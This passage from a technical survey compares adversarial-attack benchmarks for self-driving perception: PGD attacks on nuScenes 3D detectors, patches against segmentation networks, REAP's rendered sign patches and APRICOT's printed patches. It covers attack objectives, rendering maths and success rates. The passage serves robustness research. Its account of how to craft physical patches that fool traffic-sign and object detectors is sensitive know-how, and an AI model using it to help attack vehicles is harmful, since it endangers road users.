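After each step, the projection $\Pi$ pulls back any pixel that has moved further than $\epsilon$ from its original value. Yan and Yin describe PGD as the de facto choice among gradient-based attacks.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection*, ran PGD on 17 versions of nuScenes detectors. (Shaoyuan Xie is also the first author of RoboBEV.) They set $\epsilon$ to 5, apparently on the usual 0–255 pixel scale, and used between 1 and 50 steps of size 0.1. Fifty such steps add up to 5, so the number of steps, rather than $\epsilon$, limited the attack in the shorter runs.

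They also placed a computed patch at the centre of each object, at a scale of 0.1 to 0.4 relative to the object's size in the image. Both the pixel attacks and the patches came in two versions, one meant to make the detector misclassify the object and the other to cause errors in its estimates of position, orientation and speed.

Averaged over these white-box attacks at all strengths, every detector lost about half its score or more. DETR3D fell from 42.2% to 17.6%, and BEVFormer (base), which had the highest clean score, fell from 51.8% to 14.5%. The pixel attacks generally did more damage than the patches. These drops are rough because the clean scores come from the full validation set, while the attacked scores come from nuScenes-mini, a ten-scene sample that takes much less computation to attack.

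The comparison between detectors has another weakness: several of them also use earlier frames, and the researchers did not attack these consistently. They altered every frame for BEVFormer but only the current frame for BEVDepth4D and BEVDet4D. BEVDepth4D had the best score under attack, 21.4%, compared with 14.9% for the version without earlier frames, while BEVFormer (base) did slightly worse with earlier frames than without them. A patch on a real car would be visible in the earlier frames too, so BEVDepth4D's lead may be due more to its clean earlier frames than to the detector itself.

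Patches also cover part of the object, which makes it harder to detect regardless of their pattern. To measure this effect, Xie and colleagues compared some of their patches with random patterns of the same size. One patch, computed on nuScenes images, lowered a detector's score for easy objects on KITTI from 64.4 to 44.2. A random pattern lowered it to 53.6, so about half of the loss came from covering the object.

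The same control showed that one attack had failed. The group computed one patch on each of seven detectors and tested every patch on all seven. BEVDet's mean average precision was 19.2% with a random pattern and 17.6% with the patch computed on BEVDet itself. The patch computed on FCOS3D, a simpler detector that treats each camera image separately, lowered it to 10.2%, so testing BEVDet only with its own patch would have made it seem nearly immune.

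### Does robustness to corruption predict robustness to attack?

In *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested the same seven detectors against both corruptions and computed attacks on the nuScenes validation set. Five detectors used only cameras, and two (TransFusion and BEVFusion) used cameras and lidar. The tests included 12 corruptions at one medium severity level, several pixel attacks and several kinds of patch.

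The table gives the average NDS over the 12 corruptions and the NDS under two of the attacks, both white-box. The first is a ten-step PGD attack that changes each pixel value by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. The second uses patches of 5% relative size that stay fixed to the objects throughout a scene, so their shape in the image changes with the view.

| Detector | Clean | Corruptions | PGD | Fixed patches |
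|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 37.7% | 18.7% | 19.1% | 20.6% |
| BEVDet | 37.2% | 22.2% | 6.8% | 12.7% |
| BEVDepth | 40.4% | 25.9% | 7.0% | 17.7% |
| DETR3D | 42.2% | 31.5% | 15.9% | 28.3% |
| BEVFormer | 47.9% | 37.5% | 11.7% | 35.0% |
| TransFusion | 70.9% | 70.5% | 61.4% | 68.0% |
| BEVFusion | 71.4% | 69.9% | 50.1% | 63.9% |

Among the five camera-only detectors, FCOS3D is the worst under corruptions and the best under PGD. The rank correlation between the five detectors' orderings under corruptions and under PGD is −0.1, where 1 means the orderings are identical, around 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Including the two lidar detectors raises the correlation to 0.6, but only because both outperform the camera-only detectors in every test. That reflects the benefit of an extra sensor that the attack did not alter, and does not help anyone choose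 between camera models.

Scores under corruption predict the results for fixed patches much better, with a rank correlation of 0.7. Clean scores predict them even better, at 0.9, so in this small sample an engineer would have learned nothing more about patches by running the corruption test.

The detectors' designs partly explain these results. BEVFormer and DETR3D use the same type of network to extract image features, and Zhu and colleagues found that PGD disturbed those features by almost the same amount in both, so the difference must arise later. In BEVFormer, the attack produced strong signals in empty parts of the bird's-eye map, which then became false detections. PGD uses the gradient to target this weakness, whereas random noise is undirected. BEVFormer did better against fixed patches, probably because it also uses its maps from earlier frames, which makes it harder to compute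 one patch that works throughout a scene.

RoboBEV and the earlier study by Xie and colleagues allow a second comparison, because they include 11 of the same detector versions, with almost identical clean scores. The rank correlation between these versions' average scores under corruption and under attack is about 0.75, but they come from only five families of detector, and FCOS3D is not among them. Leaving FCOS3D out of Zhu's results raises the correlation between corruptions and PGD from −0.1 to 0.8. Corruption scores therefore seem to rank closely related detectors in roughly the right order for robustness to attack, but to be unreliable for a detector of a different design. Even among the 11, BEVFormer (base) had the best score under corruption but came only seventh under attack.

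Detectors also rank differently under different attacks, so a corruption test has no single ranking to predict. Xie and colleagues found that FCOS3D did slightly better than a version of BEVDepth when the pixel attack targeted the object's class (15.4% against 14.4%) and much worse when it targeted position and motion (11.0% against 16.9%). The ranking can change with the attack algorithm too. In a comparison of five detectors, DETR3D came first under one-step FGSM and third under AutoPGD, a stronger relative of PGD.

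The results alone can sometimes reveal a weak attack. A larger $\epsilon$ gives the attacker more options, so the true worst-case score cannot rise as $\epsilon$ increases. Yet in Zhu's FGSM results, DETR3D's score rose from 22.1% at $\epsilon=2$ to 24.3% at $\epsilon=8$. PGD cut the score to 5.1% at $\epsilon=8$, so FGSM's single large step had evidently overshot, and testing with FGSM alone would have overestimated the detector's robustness almost fivefold.

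### Patches on Cityscapes, in a simulator and on a billboard

All these attacks on nuScenes are digital. Giorgio Buttazzo's group at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa tested patches against segmentation networks in dataset images, in a simulator and on a real street. The experiments date from 2022 and the networks are no longer current, but few studies cover all three settings.

Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, computed their Cityscapes patches on 250 training images and tested them on all 500 validation images, which showed streets not used to compute the patches. They made some patches with expectation over transformation, to make them work under varied viewing conditions, and others without it.

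They also changed what the attack algorithm aims for. The usual loss for segmentation adds up the errors on all pixels, so pixels that are already wrong can drown out those that are still right. The researchers ignored the pixels covered by the patch and split the rest into those the network still labels correctly, with total loss $L_{\text{right}}$, and those it already gets wrong, with total loss $L_{\text{wrong}}$. Each step then changes the patch in the direction

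$$\gamma\,\frac{\nabla L_{\text{right}}}{\|\nabla L_{\text{right}}\|}+(1-\gamma)\,\frac{\nabla L_{\text{wrong}}}{\|\nabla L_{\text{wrong}}\|}.$$

One option is to set $\gamma$ to the share of pixels that the network still classifies correctly. If that share is 90%, the algorithm puts 90% of the weight on fooling the network on those pixels, and the weight shifts towards the already misclassified pixels as the attack succeeds. The group found this more effective than the usual loss, so studies that use the usual loss may underestimate what a patch can do to a segmentation network.

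The simulated tests used CARLA, a driving simulator, with the patches placed on roadside billboards. CARLA supplies the exact positions of the camera and the billboard, so the group could compute a patch for a specific billboard with the correct perspective. The group then photographed streets in their own city, computed a patch using those images, printed it on a billboard and drove past.

The patches made without expectation over transformation were the most effective on Cityscapes images but had no adversarial effect in CARLA. Those made with it were weaker on Cityscapes but had a limited effect in the simulator and on the street. Ranking the two methods by their Cityscapes results would therefore give the wrong order for real roads. Nesti and colleagues concluded that the limited real-world effect calls into question the practical importance of such attacks on segmentation in driving.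 APRICOT, a collection of photographs of printed patches, also showed that patches lose effect in the physical world, in that case against object detectors.

In *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models*, Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022) attacked three networks fast enough for use in a car and found that two patches in a scene did more damage than one. They also computed patches to hide one class, for example by making the network label pedestrians as road. However, the damage often stayed close to the patch. In those cases, a patch on a roadside billboard would have little effect on how the network labels a pedestrian crossing some distance ahead, although a patch on the pedestrian's clothing might change the label.

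The limited reach may be partly due to the networks used at the time. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which also used Cityscapes, reports that a patch's effect stays local in convolutional networks but not in vision transformers, a newer design that relates distant parts of an image to each other. The study also found that patches computed for one model had very little effect on others.

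### What pixel attacks are good for

Pixel attacks cost little to run, and another laboratory can repeat them exactly, unlike a drive past a billboard in changing sunlight. They also reveal differences that scores on clean images miss. FCOS3D and BEVDet differ by half a percentage point on clean nuScenes images, but under PGD, FCOS3D scores nearly three times as high as BEVDet. This is useful to a developer who wants to know which part of a network is fragile, even if no one ever uses PGD to attack a car.

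The usual objection is that an attacker at the roadside can't control every pixel. Xie and colleagues concede the difficulty but argue that the attack still matters if someone knows the model and has access to the running system. Rossolini and colleagues counter this line of argument by saying that an attacker with such access would have more effective options than fooling a segmentation network. That seems right for a car on the road, since someone who can rewrite the camera feed could presumably replace it with a different scene.

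In Zhu's results, PGD with $\epsilon=0.1$ lowered BEVFormer's score from 47.9% to 26.6%. Ordinary 8-bit images store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a change of 0.1 would be lost when the camera saved the picture. The result is evidence that the network is extremely sensitive, but it can't be used to judge the effect of physical attacks such as stickers or billboards.

A model that scores well against pixel attacks may still be vulnerable to patches, because a pixel attack changes the whole image slightly, while a patch can change a small area completely. FCOS3D had the best score of the five camera-only detectors under PGD, a pixel attack, but DETR3D and BEVFormer did better against fixed patches.

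Later work on nuScenes has moved towards changes that someone could physically make. *Adv3D* (2023) rendered adversarial 3D objects into the images and tested six detectors with objects computed on other models. The three detectors that use a bird's-eye map were about as robust as the three that do not, unlike in Zhu's pixel attacks. *SABER* (2025) puts an adversarial object on the road next to a vehicle, usually 10 centimetres from its rear corner, and leaves the vehicle unchanged. It measures the attack success rate against the number of vehicles detected with the object in place before the attack algorithm altered it, rather than the number detected with no object, so vehicles that the object merely hides from the camera do not inflate the rate.

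*Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compared several attacks on lidar detectors, using nuScenes and Waymo data. Detectors that group the laser points into vertical columns resisted small shifts of the points well but were vulnerable to added points. As with the camera detectors, which model looks most robust depends on the attack used.

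## REAP: adversarial patches rendered onto traffic signs in street photographs

REAP, short for "Realistic Adversarial Patch", is a benchmark of 14,651 traffic signs in 8,433 street photographs from Mapillary Vistas. Hingun and colleagues, from the University of California, Berkeley, and Microsoft, presented it at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2023. For each sign, it includes the settings that software needs to draw any digital patch onto the sign at the right angle and match its brightness to the photograph. REAP measures patches in inches. In the nuScenes experiments, researchers set the size of each patch relative to the object in the image, so their results don't show how large a sticker someone would have to print.

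### From photograph to patched sign

Mapillary Vistas outlines each sign but doesn't record its type, which REAP needed to estimate the sign's real size. REAP therefore trained a classifier on the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset, which has detailed classes but no outlines, and used it to label the signs in Vistas. The classifier was about 98% accurate on validation images, and the researchers checked doubtful labels by hand.

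The benchmark has two versions. REAP uses the 100 most common sign classes. REAP-S sorts the signs into 11 groups by shape and size, such as circles, octagons, and small, medium and large rectangles. Each REAP-S group has one assumed physical size, taken from American road-sign guidelines. An octagon, for example, is 915 millimetres wide, so a patch 10 inches (25 centimetres) square covers about 9% of it.

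Software then works out how the sign is tilted in the photograph. It replaces the sign's outline with its convex hull, the smallest shape without indentations that contains it, to smooth over labelling errors and hidden edges. It then fits an ellipse, or a polygon if the ellipse fits badly. If the shape doesn't match the predicted class, a person checks the sign. Finally, the software picks four key points, which are the ends of the ellipse's long and short axes for a circular sign and four corners for a sign with straight edges.

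These points determine a perspective transform, which maps a position $(u,v)$ on a flat drawing of the sign to a position $(u',v')$ in the photograph:

$$u'=\frac{h_1u+h_2v+h_3}{h_7u+h_8v+1},\qquad v'=\frac{h_4u+h_5v+h_6}{h_7u+h_8v+1}.$$

Four key points are enough to solve for the eight unknowns, $h_1$ to $h_8$, because each point supplies two equations. A triangular sign has only three corners, so REAP uses the simpler affine transform for these signs, with $h_7$ and $h_8$ set to zero. This transform keeps parallel lines parallel, so it cannot make the far side of a patch look smaller than the near side.

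The last adjustment is for lighting. If $P$ is the patch, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the version in the photograph is

$$P_{\text{relit}}=\alpha P+\beta.$$

The software sets $\beta$ to the 20th percentile of the pixel values on the photographed sign, and $\alpha$ to the difference between the 80th and 20th percentiles. If a sign in the shade has a 20th percentile of 0.1 and an 80th percentile of 0.5, then $\beta$ is 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 0.4, so white parts of the patch become 0.5 and black parts become 0.1. Using percentiles instead of the darkest and brightest pixels keeps a few unusual pixels from distorting the result. The same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ apply to red, green and blue, because separate values would change the patch's hue.

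All of this rendering is *differentiable*, which means that software can calculate how a small change to any pixel of the patch affects the detector's loss $L$. Let $x'$ be the patched photograph and $G$ the operation that warps the patch into place. Ignoring pixels that reach the limits of 0 or 1, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial P}=\alpha\,G^{\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial x'}.$$

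The transpose $G^{\top}$ carries the gradient back from the photograph to the flat patch, so an attack algorithm such as PGD can improve the patch as it will appear on the real sign. Without the gradient, the attacker would have to search by trial and error, or compute the patch on a flat drawing and hope that it still worked after rendering. Dim light hampers the attacker because it makes $\alpha$ small, so the same change to the print changes the photograph less.

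### How realistic the rendered patches are

To check the rendering, the researchers photographed 11 real signs, one for each REAP-S group, in four scenes with different lighting. They took each picture with and without a printed patch, giving 44 pairs. They then rendered the same patch onto the clean photograph in each pair and compared the result with the photograph of the printed patch.

The root-mean-square error in the position of the rendered patch's corners was 1.13 (presumably in pixels) with the perspective transform, 1.35 with the affine transform, and 1.72 when the software only moved and scaled the patch. The error in pixel values was 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 28 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The pixel-value error includes any colour changes from the printer and camera, but excludes errors in position because the researchers marked the patch's corners by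 hand for the lighting comparison.

The lighting rule did not clearly beat its alternatives. Two other methods had errors of 0.113 and 0.117, while the standard deviation across the photographs was about 0.035 for all three. The test also compared only positions and pixel values, not detector responses, so it does not show whether a detector that misses a sign with a rendered patch would also miss the sign with the printed one.

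### Synthetic signs and photographed signs

Hingun's group attacked the detectors Faster R-CNN, YOLOF and DINO, as well as a version of each that had undergone *adversarial training*, or training on attacked images. Their white-box attacks used one patch for each type of sign, computed to make the detector miss the sign or misclassify it. This reasonably models someone who prints many copies of one sticker. For REAP-S, they computed each patch on 50 photographs that they left out of the test.

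For comparison, REAP ran the same kind of attack on synthetic signs. It took one clean drawing of each sign, rotated it by up to 15 degrees and pasted it at a random place on a street photograph, without adjusting the lighting. The table gives the attack success rates, where "small" means one patch of 10 by 10 inches and "large" means two patches of 10 by 20 inches on the same sign.

| Detector | Small, synthetic | Small, REAP-S | Large, synthetic | Large, REAP-S |
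|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100.0% | 86.1% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | 43.9% | 5.1% | 98.8% | 53.6% |
| YOLOF, adversarially trained | 73.4% | 12.7% | 98.9% | 64.3% |
| DINO, adversarially trained | 22.6% | 0.1% | 52.7% | 4.3% |

The attack succeeded more often on synthetic signs than on photographed ones in every case, by enough to change which detector looks safer. With small patches, the adversarially trained YOLOF appeared no more robust than the ordinary Faster R-CNN on synthetic signs, but on photographed signs the attack succeeded only a third as often against YOLOF as against Faster R-CNN.

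Part of the gap may arise because the researchers computed a separate set of patches for each test. It is easier to compute a patch that works on one clean drawing than one that works on many photographed signs. The synthetic results also depend heavily on the test settings. For many signs, changing the range of rotation moved the success rate by 20 to 40 percentage points.

Hingun and colleagues conclude that results on synthetic signs do not predict results on photographed ones, but their figures for individual groups support a narrower claim. For small patches on the ordinary Faster R-CNN and YOLOF, both tests rank the 11 groups similarly, with correlations between 0.8 and 0.9. The synthetic test mainly fails to show how much the groups differ. Against YOLOF, the attack succeeded on 100% of the synthetic signs in seven groups, but on only 25.4% to 89.0% of the photographed signs in those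 groups.

Averages hide much of this variation. The 39.2% average for Faster R-CNN gives each group equal weight, although more than half of the signs are circles. Weighting the groups by their number of signs would lower it to about 32%. The success rate also depends on the size of the sign. A small patch succeeded 62.0% of the time on small rectangular signs, where it covers 23% of the sign, and 10.2% of the time on large ones, where it covers 6%.

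Some of these successes would probably not matter on the road. If a patch makes the detector mistake a small diamond for a large one, REAP-S counts that as a success. This may be why the success rate was 89.1% for small diamonds and only 6.1% for large ones.

### The effect of lighting

Much of the difference between synthetic and photographed signs seems to come from lighting. With the full rendering, Faster R-CNN had a mean average precision of 53.2% under attack on REAP-S. Leaving out the lighting adjustment lowered it to 39.3%, while replacing the perspective transform with moving and scaling lowered it only to 49.9%. For YOLOF, the corresponding figures were 47.4%, 30.6% and 46.0%.

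An unadjusted patch keeps its full contrast even on a sign in deep shade, which gives the attacker brighter whites and stronger colours than a printed patch would have in that light. Without the adjustment, the attack success rate rose by 14 percentage points for Faster R-CNN and 23 for YOLOF. This increase could account for a little under half of the gap between synthetic and photographed signs for small patches.

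The choice of lighting method also affects the results. The method with an error of 0.117 in the realism test was almost as accurate as the one REAP uses, but Faster R-CNN scored 49.0% with it instead of 53.2%. A difference of a few points between two attacks on REAP-S could therefore depend on the lighting method.

### Results on the 100 sign classes

For the full REAP benchmark, the researchers report the false negative rate, which includes signs that a detector gets wrong even without a patch.

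| Detector | No patch | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 4.3% | 15.4% | 50.0% |
| YOLOF | 18.5% | 33.7% | 72.8% |
| DINO | 14.1% | 32.0% | 62.8% |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | 3.1% | 3.8% | 13.9% |
| YOLOF, adversarially trained | 21.0% | 22.5% | 57.7% |
| DINO, adversarially trained | 9.4% | 1.8% | 3.6% |

A small patch raises the false negative rate of the ordinary detectors by 11 to 18 percentage points on REAP and by 23 to 32 points on REAP-S. One possible reason for the difference is that the researchers computed each REAP patch on only five photographs, instead of 50, to keep enough signs for the test. Another is that detectors on REAP-S must tell apart signs of the same shape but different sizes, which is hard in a photograph. Even without a patch, Faster R-CNN gets 20.2% of the signs wrong on REAP-S, compared with 4.3% on REAP.

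Some of the paper's best-known figures do not match its tables. The rise on REAP-S is given as 8 to 12 points in the text, and the conclusion states that visible patches fool an undefended model on "less than 28%" of signs. In the REAP-S table, even small patches fool DINO on 28.0% of signs and the other two models on about 39%. Hingun and colleagues note that an earlier version of the paper contained only REAP-S, under the name REAP, so these figures may be left over from that version.

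### The detector that did better with patches

Adversarial training nearly eliminated the effect of small patches on REAP. With this training, DINO's false negative rate fell from 9.4% without a patch to 1.8% with one, although a patch should make signs harder to recognise.

The researchers attribute this to DINO overfitting to the patches it saw in training. Their conference poster says that adversarial training "seems to also overfit to the attack". If the training patches appeared only on signs, the detector could have learned to treat a patch as evidence of a sign. An attacker could then stick patches on walls or lamp posts to make it detect signs that aren't there, and the false negative rate would not reveal this weakness.

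To check whether their attack was too weak, the researchers computed a separate patch for each photograph, with exact knowledge of how it would appear there. On REAP-S, this raised the success rate of small patches from 0.1% to 2.7% against the adversarially trained DINO, and from 5.1% to 16.0% against the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN. They treat these results as an upper limit on what any attacker could achieve, but a longer search might have found stronger patches, because they ran the algorithm for 100 steps instead of 1,000 to save time.

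They also covered the whole sign with a patch. On REAP-S, this fooled the adversarially trained DINO 66% of the time and every other detector more than 99% of the time. DINO could apparently still recognise many signs by their outline, which is often enough on REAP-S because its classes are shapes. On REAP, where different signs share a shape, the patch fooled DINO 78% of the time. Hingun and colleagues tentatively conclude that adversarial training works against patches, but they find the result surprising and say it needs more research.

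### Are patches less dangerous than researchers thought?

Hingun and colleagues suggest that patches may be a smaller threat than previously thought. Their tests support this because they used thousands of real signs, whereas earlier experiments with printed patches typically used a handful, and because they matched each patch to the light in the photograph. The attacks were also white-box, which favours the attacker.

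However, the claim depends mostly on patch size. The researchers point out that earlier experiments on stop signs used patches about as large as their two 10-by-20-inch ones. At that size, the attack succeeded on 82% to 86% of signs against the ordinary detectors on REAP-S, which broadly agrees with the earlier work. They argue that such large patches are likely to draw attention, but many cars could pass a defaced sign before anyone removed the patches.

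The assumed sign sizes could also make patches look weaker than they are. REAP-S treats every octagon as 36 inches wide, although American stop signs can also be 24 or 48 inches wide, and the photographs come from all over the world. On a 24-inch sign, a real 10-inch patch would cover 2.25 times as much of the sign as the rendered one. On a 48-inch sign, it would cover less of the sign than the rendered one.

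The lighting rule is also a simplification, because a single $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for the whole sign cannot reproduce a shadow across half of it, a bright reflection, or orange sunset light. It isn't clear whether these effects would help or hinder an attacker overall.

Like the *PhysPatch* test on nuScenes, REAP uses single frames, so it can't show whether a patch keeps working as the car approaches. A distant sign whose patch is only a few pixels wide counts as much as a nearby one. AdvScene addresses this by testing the same patch from many viewpoints.

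Finally, the attacks may not have been the strongest available. The main results use an algorithm called DPatch, but the researchers also tried RP2, the algorithm used to design the stop-sign stickers of 2017. On REAP-S, one version of RP2 succeeded on 48.0% of signs against the ordinary YOLOF, compared with 38.9% for the version of DPatch in the main results. The researchers acknowledge that using more photographs to compute each patch might raise the success rate further.

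Later work gives more reason to doubt that adversarial training solves the problem. In *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, Shua, David and Sharif (2024) attacked an adversarially trained classifier with four small stickers that together covered about 5% of the image, reducing its accuracy from 95.81% to 67.53%. They had first tried RP2 with its published sticker positions for stop signs, but the attack worked poorly. It became much stronger when they searched for the best positions in each image.

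This does not directly contradict REAP, because Shua and colleagues used synthetic signs from seven classes, tested a classifier instead of a detector, and tailored the stickers to each image. But it does show that a model trained to resist patches can still be vulnerable to a better attack. Zheng et al. (2025) similarly found in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* that adaptive attacks could substantially bypass existing patch defences. Their dataset has 94,000 images with 94 types of patch, a far greater variety of patches than in REAP's experiments.

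*Fool the Stoplight* (2025) describes patches placed directly under a traffic light. In tests with a research vehicle driving itself, the patches made the system read red lights as green, even though it also used a detailed map and combined detections over time. REAP places patches only on the signs themselves, so it can't measure attacks that put the patch next to the object.

Researchers still often test sign defences on older datasets or in very small experiments. *RED* (2024), which proposes redesigning road signs to make patches less effective, used GTSRB and LISA, a dataset with 16 types of American sign. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) includes a physical test with two printed bars that covered about 19% of a real speed-limit sign. The experimenters photographed the sign from four distances, the furthest only 4.58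 metres, and ran four classifiers on each picture. The classifiers got 6 of 16 answers right without the defence and 12 with it. Because the test used only four photographs of one sign, it gives little evidence of how the defence would perform on other signs or at the distances where a car has to start braking.

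## APRICOT: photographs of printed adversarial patches

REAP's patches exist only in software, so its results depend on how well the rendering imitates ink, paper and daylight. Photographs of printed patches avoid this problem. In 2019, researchers at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, collected 1,011 such photographs in a dataset called APRICOT. Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) describe it in *APRICOT* as the first public dataset of physical adversarial patches in context, meaning in ordinary surroundings instead of a laboratory.

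### The patches and the photographs

Each APRICOT patch is meant to make a detector report an object that isn't there, which is called an appearing attack. The researchers chose ten classes from COCO, a widely used collection of labelled everyday photographs: apple, backpack, bottle, cat, clock, laptop, microwave, person, potted plant and suitcase. For each class, they computed one round and one square patch against each of three detectors (Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet), making 60 patches in all.

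They used expectation over transformation, which selects the patch

$$\hat p=\arg\min_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[L\big(f(t(x,p)),\,y'\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is a background photograph from COCO, $t$ places the patch at a random position, rotation and scale, and $f$ is the detector. The loss $L$ is small when the detector outputs the target class $y'$. The transformations included every rotation within the plane of the image and scales from 5% to 50% of the image, but did not tilt the patch away from the camera.

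The researchers printed the patches 10 inches (25 centimetres) across on matte card. Twenty volunteers each received three patches at random and photographed them with their phones in at least five public places, indoors and outdoors, from various distances and angles. Each patch appears in between 10 and 42 photographs and usually fills about 2% of the image. The card is not flat in about a quarter of the photographs. Three annotators judged the viewing angle by eye and agreed on about 70% of the photographs. Only 1.5% of the photographs show a patch turned more than 45 degrees from the camera.

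### What counts as a fooling event

A normal accuracy score is impossible on APRICOT because nobody labelled the real objects in the photographs. The only labelled object is the patch. Braunegg and colleagues therefore count "fooling events", which are detections that the patch appears to have caused. A detection has to pass three tests:

- The detector's confidence is above 0.30.
- The predicted box and the patch's box have an intersection over union of at least 0.10.
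- The predicted box is no more than twice as large as the patch's box.

The low overlap requirement allows small false detections within the patch to count. If a detector reports an apple in a box that lies inside the patch and covers a fifth of it, the overlap is 0.20, which is enough. The size limit excludes detections of real objects behind the patch, such as a box around a bench that the patch is lying on, if the box is four times the size of the patch.

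A fooling event is "targeted" if the detector reports the class the patch was computed to imitate, while "untargeted" success counts a report of any class. The success rate is the share of patches with at least one fooling event, so it is not comparable to the success rates of hiding attacks.

The rule also misses errors that a patch causes elsewhere in the image. Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) point out in *Segment and Complete* that these can occur because detectors use an object's surroundings to recognise it. A patch that hid a person two metres away would score nothing on APRICOT.

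### Digital and printed patches compared

Before printing the patches, the researchers inserted each one digitally into 15 COCO images. The table compares those results with the results from the photographs. It pools all 60 patches, so two thirds of the attacks on each detector are transfer attacks.

| Detector | Targeted, digital | Targeted, printed | Untargeted, digital | Untargeted, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
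| Faster R-CNN | 24% | 11% | 77% | 38% |
| SSD | 9% | 2% | 65% | 17% |
| RetinaNet | 27% | 4% | 76% | 31% |

Untargeted success was lower by half or more on every detector when the patches were printed and photographed than when they were digital. Both tests used the same patches, detectors and counting rule, but the scenes and patch sizes differed. The digital patches filled 5% to 25% of the image, and about a third of them filled less than 10%. In the photographs, 94% filled less than 10%. Larger patches work better, so some of the apparent loss from printing is due to size.

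Braunegg and colleagues also report results separately for small, medium and large patches, which allows a rough correction for patch size. The next table covers only white-box attacks. Its middle column is an average of the digital success rates, weighted by the proportion of each patch size in the photographs.

| Detector and type of success | Digital | Digital, with the photographs' mix of sizes | Printed |
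|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, targeted | 50% | 9% | 17% |
| SSD, targeted | 23% | 6% | 6% |
| RetinaNet, targeted | 39% | 8% | 3% |
| Faster R-CNN, untargeted | 89% | 80% | 43% |
| SSD, untargeted | 70% | 55% | 20% |
| RetinaNet, untargeted | 78% | 62% | 29% |

With this correction, the large drop in targeted success mostly disappears, and against Faster R-CNN the printed patches do better than the digital ones. Most of the drop in untargeted success remains. The correction is incomplete because "small" covers everything under 10% of the image. The small digital patches filled at least 5%, while a typical printed one filled about 2%. That is probably also smaller than any patch used to train the attack. APRICOT therefore shows that patches in casual photographs succeed much less often than patches pasted into images, but not how much of the loss comes from the printing, the lighting or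 the camera.

A cleaner experiment would photograph each scene with and without the printed patch, insert the same patch digitally into the clean photograph at the same size and angle, and run the detector on both the printed and digital versions. REAP's realism test used such pairs of photographs but did not compare detections.

### How much of the effect is adversarial

Untargeted success is also doubtful evidence that an attack worked, because a detector may misclassify any bright piece of card. Square patches were often detected as kites, and in the digital test round ones were often detected as doughnuts. The researchers suggest that kite detections are common because kites share the patches' bright colours. They did not photograph plain or randomly coloured cards of the same shape, so nobody knows how often those would have caused similar errors.

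The transfer results also suggest that the computed pattern was not the main reason the patches worked. On Faster R-CNN, printed patches computed for that detector had an untargeted success rate of 43%, compared with 39% for patches computed for SSD and 33% for those computed for RetinaNet. If the pattern were the main reason, the patches made for Faster R-CNN should have had a much larger lead.

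Targeted success is harder to explain as an ordinary mistake, since a coloured square doesn't normally look like a suitcase. But some patches contain areas that resemble their target, such as apple-like shapes. Braunegg and colleagues argue that these may still be adversarial if the detector responds to them more strongly than it would to a real apple.

APRICOT's finding about steep angles is weaker. The paper reports that severely angled patches had the highest untargeted success "by a large margin", but only 15 photographs show patches at such angles, and nine of those show patches computed for Faster R-CNN.

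### Finding the patches

APRICOT also tests defences that try to find a patch before it does harm. Since it has no training set, the researchers trained patch detectors on COCO images with digitally inserted patches and ran them on APRICOT's photographs. When they trained a detector to find ordinary objects as well, its average precision for patches was 94.3% at an overlap of 0.5. A detector trained in the same way on squares and circles of random noise reached 93.6%.

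The second detector was trained without any adversarial patterns, so the high score mostly reflects how conspicuous APRICOT's patches are. The detector's false alarms tended to be colourful, highly textured objects. A patch designed to blend in with a road sign could be much harder to find. Braunegg and colleagues also expect that an attacker with full access to the patch detector could evade it.

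Liu's group wanted to remove patches from the image instead of just reporting them, which requires knowing which pixels belong to the patch. APRICOT marks patches only with bounding boxes, so the group traced the outline of every patch and published the outlines as APRICOT-Mask. Their defence finds the patch, estimates its full shape and blacks out that area before the object detector runs. On APRICOT's photographs, it lowered the success rate of targeted attacks from 7.97% to 2.17%.

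Those percentages correspond exactly to 11 and 3 of the 138 photographs in APRICOT's small development set, but to no whole number of photographs in the larger test set or the full collection. The apparent improvement therefore seems to rest on eight photographs. When so few patches work even without a defence, it is difficult to tell a good defence from a mediocre one.

### Why APRICOT is not a driving benchmark

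Braunegg and colleagues motivate their work with the example of a patch on the road that makes a self-driving car detect another car and swerve. But the ten target classes don't include "car" or any kind of sign, and "person" is the only one that would normally matter to a driver. According to MITRE's *APRICOT* page, the photographs are meant for use with COCO and with detectors trained on it. A sign detector trained on Mapillary's 313 classes could not produce a targeted event, because none of those classes is a target.

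The photographs also have little in common with what a car's camera records. For a two-megapixel camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a 10-inch patch would fill 2% of the image only at about 2.5 metres. At 30 metres it would be 17 pixels wide. Volunteers took still pictures from wherever they liked, so the dataset has no image sequences from a car approaching a patch and can't be used to test whether a false object would persist long enough to affect the car's path.

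APRICOT's patches also become outdated, because the researchers computed them for three detectors of the 2010s and they can test newer models only as transfer attacks. If all 60 patches fail against a current detector, the detector may be robust, or the patches may fail only because none was computed for it. REAP, by Hingun and colleagues, lets anyone compute a new patch for a new detector, whereas a printed collection would need new prints and photographs each time.

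### Later collections: T-shirts and traffic lights

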